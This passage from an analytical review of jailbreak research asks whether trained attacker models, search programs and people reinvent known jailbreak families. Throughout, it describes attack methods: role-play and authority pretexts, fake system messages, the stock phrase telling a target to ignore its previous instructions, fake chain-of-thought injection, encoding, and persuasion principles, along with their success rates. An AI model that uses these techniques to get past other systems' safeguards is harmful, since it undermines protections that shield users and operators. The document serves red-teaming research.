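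Zero had other help, however. Its instructions named no technique, but they told it to analyse the request and "create an innovative attack strategy". Zero was also rewarded for variety and practised on the weakened targets. Those targets seem to have mattered, because when the researchers trained an attacker directly against the ordinary target, its reward never rose steadily. According to Guo and colleagues, an earlier system called Auto-RT deals with the same problem by ending some exploration early and using a reward that tracks progress.

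Zero wasn't ignorant of jailbreaks either. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, almost two years after DAN appeared, so Zero lacked only the extra training. It's also unclear which methods Zero reinvented, if any. A standard classifier labeled its attacks as successful or not, and text-similarity scores measured their variety, but neither identifies the families of jailbreaks it used.

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tried reward alone on much harder requests. These were requests for instructions for making dangerous or illegal substances, and an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed on each of them in thousands of attempts. The new attacker was Qwen3.5-9B, and the targets were two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, with Gemma tested both with and without reasoning. Training the attacker directly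 on a single request produced successful attacks in only one of the twelve combinations of request and target. Even for this baseline, they first had to train the attacker lightly against refusing, because otherwise it often declined to write attacks.

Their solution, the curriculum of models, is similar to Guo and colleagues' weakened targets. They make a version of the target that rarely refuses by adding a set of changes, ΔW, to its original weights W₀. They then train the attacker against a series of targets with weights

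W₀ + α · ΔW

where α falls from 1 to 0 in five equal steps. The attacker moves to the next target whenever its average score reaches 60 out of 100, and it finishes on the original model. With this curriculum, it had at least some success in all twelve combinations, at average rates between less than 1% and 61%.

Direct training worked much better when the attacker trained on eight requests at once. Against gpt-oss-120b, it succeeded in 56% of attempts at requests outside its training set, about the same as with the curriculum (54%). Against Gemma it succeeded in only 7%, and two of its three runs had almost no success. The researchers suggest that a mixture of requests can act as a natural curriculum, because the attacker succeeds early on the easier ones. Whether reward alone can find a jailbreak seems to depend largely on whether the attacker's existing behaviour ever produces one by chance.

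### Experts, tutors and commands

Burzyński and colleagues read successful prompts from the single-request runs against Gemma with reasoning. Attackers trained separately on different substances used similar strategies. They often gave the target the role of an authority, such as a scientist, professor or tutor, and presented the request as coursework, research or quality control. These strategies are forms of role-play and the research pretext, and the researchers note their resemblance to known persona jailbreaks.

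In one successful run, the prompts moved from openly adversarial scenarios towards academic ones as the target became harder, which suggests that feedback from the target shaped the strategy. But a model that knew both approaches from its training data would also drop the first when it stopped working, so the change doesn't show that the attacker derived the strategy. The evidence is also informal, because the researchers identified the patterns by reading prompts and traced the change over a single run. The attacker wrote its prompts from a description of the behaviour to elicit, and any hint about framing in its instructions would further weaken the case for rediscovery.

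The reward may partly explain why the attackers used these roles. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave no credit for general discussion and gave higher scores for more concrete technical detail. We expect a tutor or senior researcher to answer in detail, so these roles suit the scoring rules as well as the target.

A different reward led to a very different style of attack. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they trained it to attack an AI agent with simulated email, banking and other tools. The attacker, called Slingshot, had to talk the agent into an action it would normally refuse, such as sending out private data. They instructed Slingshot to be stealthy and allowed it to ask directly or trick the agent, but they named no technique. The test environment could check whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, so success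 didn't depend on a judge's assessment.

Training raised the attacker's success rate on 41 difficult held-out tasks from 1.7% to 67%. Slingshot learned to send short, insistent commands that resemble a system prompt or a software instruction, a style Nellessen and Kachman named "imperative overloading". They had expected it to develop complex social engineering. The style emerged even though a judge model gave partial credit for the quality of each attempt, including how well the attacker carried out any persuasion.

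This shows that reward can lead a model away from the best-known jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence against persuasion than it seems, because Slingshot had little room to persuade gradually. In multi-turn training, it could send at most three messages of 64 tokens each. In the comparison run, it had 1,024 tokens but only one message. Slingshot was also instructed to use as few turns as possible. The style isn't entirely new, since imitating a message from someone with more authority over the model is an old trick. The claim that this version is a distinct strategy rests on the researchers' own reading of the transcripts.

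Slingshot's learned attacks were also partly specific to its target. Without further training, it succeeded in 56% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none against Claude 3 Haiku. Much of the Gemini result was due to that model's compliance, since the untrained attacker model already succeeded against it 41% of the time with ordinary, non-adversarial instructions.

### Fixed and adapting targets

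Strategy collapse is especially likely when the target never changes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, studied a target that adapts. Their system, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model as both attacker and target. They applied it to five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and compared it with training an attacker alone against a fixed target. The attacker's instructions described jailbreaking as strategically rewriting a simple harmful prompt into a more complicated one that gets past the safeguards, but didn't list any ways of doing this.

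GPT-4o then labelled about 250 late-stage attacks from each kind of attacker, choosing the dominant tactic in each from a published list of 35. The entropy of the tactic distribution is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. The effective number of tactics is 2^H, the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy.

| | Attacker trained alone | Self-RedTeam |
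|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy H | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The attacker trained alone nearly always placed the request in a detailed narrative, which is close to fictional framing. Self-RedTeam mostly used milder wording, used a detailed narrative or only implied the harm, and it sometimes used moral justifications or coded language. The sample includes rewrites of both harmful and harmless requests, because the attacker also earned reward for getting the target to refuse a harmless one. On the harmless requests alone, the difference was smaller, with entropies of 1.71 and 2.29.

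Liu and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam's attacks as genuinely novel. GPT-4o labelled the attacks by choosing from a list of known tactics, so the labels can't establish this. The other evidence is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. The starting model's perplexity was 24.74 on Self-RedTeam's attacks, against a baseline of 8.62. In the paper's main text, the baseline is the attacker trained alone, but in an appendix it is the untrained model. Either way, strange wording can raise perplexity as easily as a new idea can, so the result shows that training changed how the attacker writes, but not whether it found new methods.

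### GPT-Red

OpenAI has done by far the largest training run of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained starting from GPT-5.5, with roughly as much computing power as it uses to train its recent production models with reinforcement learning.

GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injection, which differs from jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, someone without the authority to instruct the model slips it instructions, for example in a web page or email that it reads for a user. The requested action may be ordinary, such as uploading a file, but the model should not take instructions from that person. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, but less, so its results are only indirect evidence about how models arrive at the known jailbreak families.

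In a typical round of training, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the target model to leak simulated private data, and one place where it can insert text. It tests attacks on the target, revises them and submits one. If automatic checks find that the attack breaks the rules, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise, it gets a reward if the attack succeeds. The target gets a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. The targets are a varied group of models that train at the same time as GPT-Red.

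OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the system with human red-teamers on scenarios from an earlier prompt-injection contest, which GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and the humans in 13%. The special training accounts for only part of this lead, since GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could test attacks on the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

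Many of the attacks resembled known methods. Early in training, the attacker told the target to ignore its previous instructions. To change prices on an office vending machine run by an AI agent, GPT-Red used an authority pretext, adding false metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. In related experiments, an attacker used encoding to hide a banned word, writing it in character codes.

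The main attack that OpenAI describes as new is the "fake chain-of-thought". The inserted text imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target treats an instruction as a decision it has already made. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues say they discovered the attack independently and that it was new at the time, but acknowledge that Ye and colleagues discovered it concurrently in a separate 2026 paper.

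In the training runs that Wallace and colleagues examined, fake reasoning appeared only late, after simpler attacks such as fake system messages. This fits somewhat better with the attacker working out the method than recalling it, because an attacker that knew the method well could have used it from the start. Working it out also seems plausible because imitating the target's own reasoning is a fairly short step from imitating the developer. But a method the model had read about and rarely used would also appear late, once the targets had learned to resist the more common attacks. Outsiders can't rule this out, since they don't know what was in GPT-5.5's training data and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

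"Novel" can also mean new to real-world attacks rather than newly invented. In a post about Atlas, its web browser, OpenAI says that its automated red teaming is "discovering novel attack strategies internally before they show up in the wild". A strategy from a published paper could fit that description if no criminal had used it yet.

OpenAI had to work to keep GPT-Red's attacks varied. In preliminary experiments with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the target was learning too. This is hard to reconcile with Self-RedTeam, where one adapting target was enough to keep several tactics in use. Self-RedTeam stopped after 200 training steps, so perhaps its attacker would have narrowed later. OpenAI solved the problem by using many targets with different weaknesses, so the attacker earned more reward by probing each one. Wallace and colleagues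 also trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on those models.

### What the reward leaves out

None of these studies rewarded success alone. The researchers added conditions to keep the attacks relevant, readable or realistic, which made some families of attacks harder to find.

| Attacker | Conditions beyond success | Families this discourages |
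|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | During warm-up, a classifier must recognise the original request in the prompt; one message only | Encoding, gradual escalation |
| Self-RedTeam | A rewritten harmful prompt must still look harmful to a classifier; one message only | Encoding, payload splitting, gradual escalation |
| Curriculum of models | The answer must contain credible technical detail; one message only | Gradual escalation |
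| Slingshot | Penalties for gibberish and for refusals; at most three short messages | Optimised token strings, gradual escalation |
| GPT-Red, in its jailbreak training | The attack must resemble a plausible user conversation | Optimised token strings, many forms of encoding |

These attackers often settled on roles, stories and pretexts partly because of what they were allowed to do. Those methods fit easily into a single readable message that still states the request. Most of the attackers had no opportunity to use gradual escalation, so its absence from most of the results is almost no evidence about whether a model could reinvent it.

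A reward for variety has a similar limitation. Jailbreak-R1's diversity reward compares the wording and meaning of prompts, so an attacker can earn it by placing the same role-play idea in many settings. A target that adapts gives a stronger incentive to change methods, because it can learn to resist an idea however the attacker words it. Even then, an attacker that has been exposed to many families of jailbreaks can switch between them without inventing any.

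The starting model matters most for separating rediscovery from recall, but these studies provide little evidence about its effect. Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.5 all came out after the seven families were public. Guo and colleagues varied their attacker's exposure to jailbreaks, but only by adding jailbreaks to a model that had probably already been trained on descriptions of them. Comparing their two versions therefore shows the effect of additional exposure, not what the same reward would produce in a model that had never encountered a jailbreak.

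## What do attackers find when they cannot have read the literature?

A language model trained before anyone wrote about jailbreaks cannot reproduce them from its training data. The AI company DeepMind built an attacker from such a model almost ten months before ChatGPT's release, and its results come closest to a clean-room test of a language model as an attacker. Two other useful comparisons are search programs, which are not trained on text, and people who attacked chatbots without studying the published methods. None of this evidence comes from a full clean-room test, sometimes because of the attacker and sometimes because of the target.

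### An attacker from February 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher as both attacker and target. The target's prompt described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and included a sample conversation. The attacker had to write questions that would make this chatbot reply offensively, and a classifier judged the replies.

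Perez and colleagues prompted the attacker, Gopher, with only the heading for a list of questions to ask someone, which gave no hint of a method. Gopher continued the list. The first half a million questions were mostly small talk, and 3.7% of them got an offensive reply. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had worked, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using three strengths of KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

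| Attacker | Questions that got an offensive reply | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had settled on asking, in many wordings, what someone would do if nobody could see them. This removes the consequences of bad behaviour, much like the hypothetical framing in later jailbreaks. The attacker's questions were also less direct than those people had written. In an earlier dataset of human attacks on chatbots, about 36% of the opening questions were themselves offensive, compared with 19% of this attacker's.

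Gopher, the attacker, occasionally generated the question even before reinforcement learning, as part of a cluster of successful questions about being invisible, having a day without rules, or acting without repercussions. The reward then made it far more common. Gopher presumably learned the question from human writing, where it goes back at least to Plato, who used a shepherd with a ring of invisibility to ask why anyone behaves justly. But Gopher is unlikely to have learned it as a way to attack chatbots.

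The result looks more like blind search than derivation. In this experiment the attacker wrote a single question and never saw the reply, so it couldn't have reasoned about why some questions worked. Training reinforced the successful ones. The search was through ordinary human questions, though, which are much more likely to work than random text.

Gopher's training data may have included accounts of attacks on chatbots too, since people wrote about how users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist messages in 2016. The classifier that supplied the reward had also learned from the dataset of human attacks, which could teach the attacker what counts as offensive but little about how to elicit it.

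The target is a bigger problem because it had no refusal training, only an introductory prompt that asked for good manners and showed a few polite refusals. The attacker also had no refused request to get past. Any offensive reply counted as a success, and the chatbot sometimes gave one to an innocent question. The attacker therefore found a precursor of a jailbreak.

One of the chatbot's replies suggests that the precursor is a close one. When the untrained attacker asked what it would do with all the money and power in the world, the chatbot replied that its creators probably hoped it would use its power for good, but that hypothetically it would start by taking over the world. The hypothetical framing seems to have given it an excuse to ignore the introduction. This is a single reply that the researchers chose to print.

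Perez and colleagues also had the two models hold whole conversations. The attacker got a hint this time, because its prompt told it to provoke the chatbot subtly without being too toxic itself. Offensive replies became more common as the conversations went on, especially after earlier offensive replies. In one conversation, the attacker complains about someone, accepts the chatbot's offer to write an angry email, and then asks for insults and threats. This resembles the gradual escalation that the blog post described ten months later as "boiling the frog". But the chatbot suggested the swear words itself, so the conversation may have drifted into abuse without the attacker planning it.

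Researchers can still use old models as attackers. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained it with reinforcement learning and a very weak KL penalty, and generated 40,000 attacks for its instruction-following tests. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so its training data can't have included DAN. If a known jailbreak family appeared among those attacks, the model would not have recalled it from training.

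It wouldn't be strong evidence of derivation either, because a model as small as GPT-2 can do little reasoning. Old models in general have this problem. Gopher was large for its time, but it was far weaker than the reasoning models that researchers now use as attackers. Nearly all models capable enough to test whether jailbreaks get reinvented are also recent enough to have been trained on text about them.

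### Search programs that have read nothing

A program that swaps tokens at random has no training data, so it can't have learned from published jailbreaks, however recent it is. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes one such program, RAILS. It attaches random tokens to a harmful request, tries random changes to them, and keeps the changes that make the target model more likely to begin its answer by complying. Unlike Greedy Coordinate Gradient, it needs only the target's next-token probabilities, not its gradients.

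RAILS achieved a success rate of 90.2% against Llama 2 and 100% against three other open-weight models, with up to 20 strings per request. Strings found on open-weight models also worked on commercial ones, for 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old, but the results show that an attacker can break a safety-trained model without knowing any published method. But the first success against Llama 2 took an average of 173 rounds of 1,024 candidate strings each, or about 177,000 candidates. Kang and colleagues, who had an idea of what might work, needed fewer than ten attempts per prompt.

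Nurlanov and colleagues also make a claim about reinvention. They write that RAILS "automatically rediscovers sophisticated jailbreak primitives", and they sort what it found under six labels:

- role-playing
- instruction manipulation, which tries to override the target's instructions
- code injection, which imitates program code
- technical jargon
- formatting, which breaks up the text with separators
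- linguistic obfuscation, which uses rare syntax or misspellings

Formatting and instruction manipulation were the most common. Role-playing and obfuscation correspond to two of the seven families.

The evidence for these labels is weak. The paper illustrates each with one short fragment, and the one for role-playing is five words long and mentions a chef. The researchers labelled the strings themselves. They don't report any blind labelling, or any check of how often the same labels would fit random strings that the search had not selected.

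That second check is important because random tokens already look like several of these techniques. A model's vocabulary is built to cover web pages and source code, among other text, so a random handful of tokens is likely to include punctuation, bits of code, technical terms and broken words. Four of the six labels (code injection, technical jargon, formatting and obfuscation) could describe the random tokens the search started with. Formatting may be common simply because separators are common in the vocabulary, although some separators may also help confuse the target.

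Instruction manipulation is less likely to appear by chance, but the scoring rule in RAILS favors it. The rule rewards strings that make the target begin with a particular compliant phrase, and telling the target how to begin is a direct way to do that. Two of the strings in the paper contain the first word of that phrase. The search may have found a way to satisfy the rule that happens to look like a known jailbreak.

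The targets' replies are better evidence for the claim than the labels are, because they show how an attack string affected the targets, while a label records only how it looked to a person. In one example, the researchers attached the same string to a request about compromising a high-security laboratory and sent it to seven models. One refused, and the other six answered with invented characters, dialogue or an openly fictional scenario. Most of the string is unreadable, but it includes a word for dialogue, so it seems to have worked as fictional framing. This is only one example, and the researchers chose it.

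A search program with no training data can still be influenced by published jailbreaks if its target was trained on them. RAILS keeps whatever the target responds to, and some of its targets, such as Llama 3, came out after all seven families were public. If a target learned from forum posts how a chatbot behaves when told to play DAN, it might respond more readily to some role-play text. The search would then find role-play partly because the target was trained on those posts.

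Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe *AutoDAN*, a search program that builds readable prompts from scratch, one token at a time (it is unrelated to the similarly named AutoDAN-Turbo). They report that it produces strategies familiar from hand-written jailbreaks "despite having no prior knowledge about them". This claim is easier to check than the one about RAILS, because a person can read the prompts and see whether they use role-play.

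But the program relies on a language model to make its text readable. It scores each possible next token partly on whether the token helps the attack and partly on the probability the model assigns it. The attack score has a large effect when many words would fit, but the model's probabilities mostly determine the choice when grammar leaves few options. In an illustration by Zhu and colleagues, adding the attack score replaced four of the five leading candidates in the first situation but only one of the five in the second.

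Nobody gave AutoDAN a list of strategies, but the language model inside it was trained on a great deal of human writing, possibly including jailbreaks. Once the search has produced the start of a familiar phrase, the model can complete it from what it learned in training. AutoDAN therefore combines blind search with recall.

### People who hadn't studied the methods

Ganguli and colleagues also collected their attacks before DAN existed. The crowdworkers received some example topics but no methods, and the instructions asked them to be creative. The role-play attacks that the researchers reported came from their own informal tests, not from this large collection.

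The crowdworkers are therefore no evidence that ordinary people come up with role-play, though experts at Anthropic did so before DAN. The staff's version included asking the model to enter a named "mode", as ChatGPT users later did. Because they worked with language models every day, they had probably seen the models imitate characters, so asking for a malevolent character was a small step.

Most crowdworkers had little need for role-play, so its absence from the dataset doesn't show that the idea is hard to find. About 70% of the attacks were on models with no safety training, which had at most a prompt asking them to behave well. About 20% were on the model trained to be harmless with reinforcement learning. Pay also discouraged experimentation, because most workers earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, and some reused a simple template to finish faster. Roughly 80%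 of the attacks came from about 50 people, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

A later experiment came closer to testing whether people reinvent jailbreaks without having seen them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 participants to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but deliberately showed no examples. Participants had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers classed the 46 who chose 5 or lower as novices and the rest as experts.

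Thirty-nine of the novices started with the plain request, compared with 11 of the experts, and it always failed. About half the novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these also failed. Most of the experts imitated existing jailbreaks and often reused names such as DAN. But novices also "originally came up with similar strategies", according to Yu and colleagues, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. A common approach was to disguise the purpose of the request. Some novices claimed that the story would protect someone from harm, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

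The novices had probably not memorised any prompts, since theirs lacked the names and stock phrases that the experts copied. It is less certain that they came up with their methods independently. All of them had used ChatGPT, DAN had already been in the national press, and someone who rates their knowledge at 5 out of 10 has presumably heard something about jailbreaks. The explanation may also have helped them, because it followed the paper's definition of jailbreak prompts as hiding a malicious request in an innocent-looking context. That comes close to describing fictional framing and the research pretext. The experiment also used only one request and one target.

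Half the participants were allowed to use ChatGPT. Some asked it for excuses a criminal might give, without asking for a jailbreak, and it suggested several pretexts already used in jailbreak prompts. This is one of the few results here that directly concerns a model. ChatGPT could have known these excuses from crime stories and news reports, without having read about jailbreaks. But a person had already come up with the harder idea, that an excuse would help.

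A much larger collection comes from ordinary chatbot users who had not been asked to attack anything. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took 16,854 harmful prompts from two public sets of chat logs. GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of tactics in them, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters. Role-play, fictional characters and coded language were among the most common themes.

These users had access to the literature, however. One example prompt in *WildTeaming at Scale* orders the model to answer as DAN, so at least some users were copying. Some role-play may not have been a trick, because a user who asks a chatbot to play a sexual character may simply want the role-play. As with AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies, the number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of methods, because the researchers' starting list of 35 tactics includes asking politely and adding irrelevant details. The collection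 shows that these ideas are popular, but not how many people thought of them independently.

In 2025, an AI safety researcher was using models to write realistic transcripts of misbehaving AI agents, as training data for monitoring systems. The researcher realised that the prompt could be misused, and with minor changes it worked as a jailbreak on three of four leading models. Each technique in the prompt was there because it improved the transcripts, but a later literature search found that all of them, including authority, fictional and persona framing, were already documented. An AI safety researcher has very likely heard of those three, so the case shows that someone can combine known methods into a jailbreak unintentionally, but it is only weak evidence of independent invention.

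The human cases suggest that people easily come up with role-play, fictional framing and false pretexts. People have long experience of pretending, lying and making excuses, and can readily do the same with a chatbot. There is much less evidence that they come up with the less obvious families of methods. For instance, payload splitting isn't among the strategies that Yu and colleagues identified in their participants' attempts.

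None of this shows directly what a model would do. A model has read about lying and pretending, so it might make the same step, but it might also know a lot about deception and never think to use it on another model. The closest direct test is still Gopher, where the attacker found a promising hypothetical but the target barely resisted.

The grades below describe how close each case comes to a clean-room test, judged by the attacker's exposure alone.

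| Case | Grade | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher as attacker (Perez and colleagues) | Close | Recall of the jailbreak literature, which did not yet exist | Whether the same attacker could have beaten a target trained to refuse; whether it could reason its way to a method |
| GPT-2 as attacker (*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*) | Close | Recall of the jailbreak literature | What a capable model would find, since GPT-2 is very small |
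| RAILS (Nurlanov and colleagues) | Close | Any recall by the search program | Whether the labels fit better than chance; whether the target's own exposure shaped the result |
| AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | Partial | A list of strategies supplied by people | Recall by the language model that keeps the prompts readable |
| Anthropic's staff, before DAN (Ganguli and colleagues) | Close | Copying DAN or later prompts | Whether people without their expertise would find role-play |
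| Crowdworkers (Ganguli and colleagues) | Close | Copying DAN or later prompts | Whether they would have found role-play if most targets had refused |
| Self-rated novices (Yu and colleagues) | Partial | Examples supplied by the experimenters | Earlier exposure through the press or friends; hints in the explanation |
| Ordinary chatbot users (*WildTeaming at Scale*) | Weak | Instructions from researchers to attack | How many users copied their prompts from others |
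| Safety researcher's data-generation prompt | Weak | Deliberate assembly of a jailbreak from published techniques | What the researcher already knew about those techniques |

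## Why would independent attackers arrive at the same methods?

Anthropic's staff used role-play before DAN existed, so copying can't explain why they used it. Novices invented false pretexts in an experiment that gave them no examples, so copying may not explain their methods either. Attackers who have never read about jailbreaks might still converge because their targets share the same weaknesses, so the same methods work for everyone, or because everyone already knows how to deceive people.

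### Two ways safety training can fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attack can make the first two aims conflict with the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining teaches a model to handle far more kinds of text than safety training covers, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

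A simplified formula covers both. Safety training by reinforcement learning often uses the same KL penalty as the attacker training described earlier. If training reaches the optimum, then for any prompt

odds of complying after training = odds before training × exp(−Δ/β)

Δ is the extra reward for refusing rather than complying, and β again sets the strength of the penalty. Attacks that exploit competing objectives raise the first factor by making compliance the natural continuation, or reduce Δ because the model was also rewarded for following instructions. Attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation use forms of prompt that training never included, so the model may behave as if Δ were close to zero.

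Wei and colleagues tested competing objectives by making small changes to their attacks on GPT-4, using 32 harmful prompts. Asking the model to begin with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of the prompts, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Rules that banned the usual wording of refusals worked on 25%, and the reversed rules worked on none. To test mismatched generalisation, they encoded requests in Base64, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

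The table applies the two ideas to the seven families and adds an ordinary precedent for each.

| Family | Failure that could explain it | Precedent outside jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Competing objectives: staying in character against refusing | Acting, impersonation |
| Fictional framing | Competing objectives: completing the story against refusing | Fables that criticise a ruler |
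| Authority or research pretext | Competing objectives: helping a legitimate user against refusing | Impostors, false credentials |
| Encoding | Mismatched generalisation | Ciphers, though these usually hide a message from a third party |
| Payload splitting | Mismatched generalisation | Dividing a job among helpers who each see one part |
| Gradual escalation | Either, but only in hindsight | Starting with a small favour |
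| Optimised token strings | Both in part | None |

Wei and colleagues left multi-turn attacks as an open question, so their theory did not predict gradual escalation. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own tests, suggests that such attacks work because safety data consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges. That would be mismatched generalisation, but competing objectives could equally explain why the attacks work, since a late refusal breaks with the conversation so far. The theory is less convincing here because it can explain the result either way.

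Gaps in safety training explain optimised token strings somewhat better. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for strings that make the target model start to comply. These strings are usually gibberish, and safety training probably contains little of it. This explains why such strings could exist, but not which ones work or why anyone would think of them without a search program.

Mismatched generalisation also predicts that safety training will have gaps, but not where they will be. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* reports that rewording harmful requests as questions about the past raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 1% for direct requests to 88% with up to 20 rewordings of each. Using the future tense worked less well. The gap evidently depended on tense, which few people would have guessed.

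To converge on a particular gap, attackers also need similar ideas about what a model can read. Wei and colleagues saw a hint of this when they asked models to invent a way to obfuscate a request. Claude chose Base64, and GPT-4 chose Spanish with numbers and symbols in place of some letters. Claude could have chosen Base64 without knowing of it as a jailbreak, because it is so common in web pages and code. But the researchers had supplied the idea of obfuscation, and the Base64 jailbreak had been public for months.

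### Do different models share the same weaknesses?

A jailbreak transfers when a prompt made for one model also works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer more readily between models that represent text in similar ways. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, and each model answered the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1. They measured a prompt's strength on one model by its average score there, and counted it as successful on another model if its best score on that model reached 0.5.

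To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and linked each prompt to the 100 others whose internal representations were closest. If G and G′ are the sets of links in two models, their similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity isn't necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

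Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They included some of the imitator's own refusals in the training so that it would stay safe. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator were more successful against the model it had imitated than before the training. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

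They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw than the failure of safety training to generalise, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. Imitation might also give the two models the same gaps in generalisation, in which case the jailbreaks would transfer for the reason Wei and colleagues gave.

An older result is consistent with the imitation experiment. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites a finding that token strings optimised on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the rate for GPT-3.5 was so high.

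Some methods transfer between models much better than others. Xu and colleagues built attacks on four models and tried them on three others. Persuasion attacks from PAP transferred 36% of the time, and cipher attacks 4%. The three targets had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, so some may have been too small to read the ciphers. Still, if persuasion works on most models, attackers working separately on different models are more likely to arrive at it.

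The shared weakness may be that models represent harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a distinct internal signal for each. In its experiments, some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. On the model Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal recognised persuasion attacks with 75% accuracy, according to the authors' summary. Persuasion therefore seems mostly to suppress the refusal without convincing the model that the request is harmless, as one would expect from competing objectives. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families and hypothesizes that certain jailbreaks exploit it.

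But attacks don't work the same way inside every model. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared the likeliest openings of a model's reply with and without an attack. In Gemma 4, 76% of the risky openings under attack were not among the candidates measured without it. In Qwen 3.8, 57% were already candidates but became risky only in the context of the attack. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert examined several kinds of attack and concluded that some families share a route through the model, while rewritten instructions take another. These findings are evidence against a single flaw common to all models, but attackers might still converge on the same methods. They usually see only the replies, and the same method can work on two models for different internal reasons.

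### Tricks that are older than chatbots

Attackers could also draw the same methods from general human knowledge. Satirists have hidden criticism in fables, impostors have claimed authority they lacked, and money launderers have split large deposits into small ones to avoid reporting rules. Ordinary training text contains many accounts of such tricks. To use one as a jailbreak, a model has to infer that it might also work on another model.

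The trick also has to work on a model. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion from a well-known psychology book by Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a similar one that did not, and they ran 126,000 conversations in total. The persuasive prompts raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was positive in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant in 19.

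Commitment, in which the user first makes an easier, related request, raised compliance the most, from 47% to 83%. This is a two-step version of gradual escalation, and an attacker could learn it from door-to-door sales. Appeals to authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%.

Meincke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that models learn these responses from human text, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that training on human feedback reinforces the responses. If so, the two explanations for convergence are partly the same, because the attacker learns the trick from human writing, which also makes the target susceptible to it.

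The experiment shows that persuasion affects whether models comply with borderline requests, but it is weaker evidence about requests that models reliably refuse. The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied without persuasion. People also chose the persuasion principles and wrote the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would think of using those principles.

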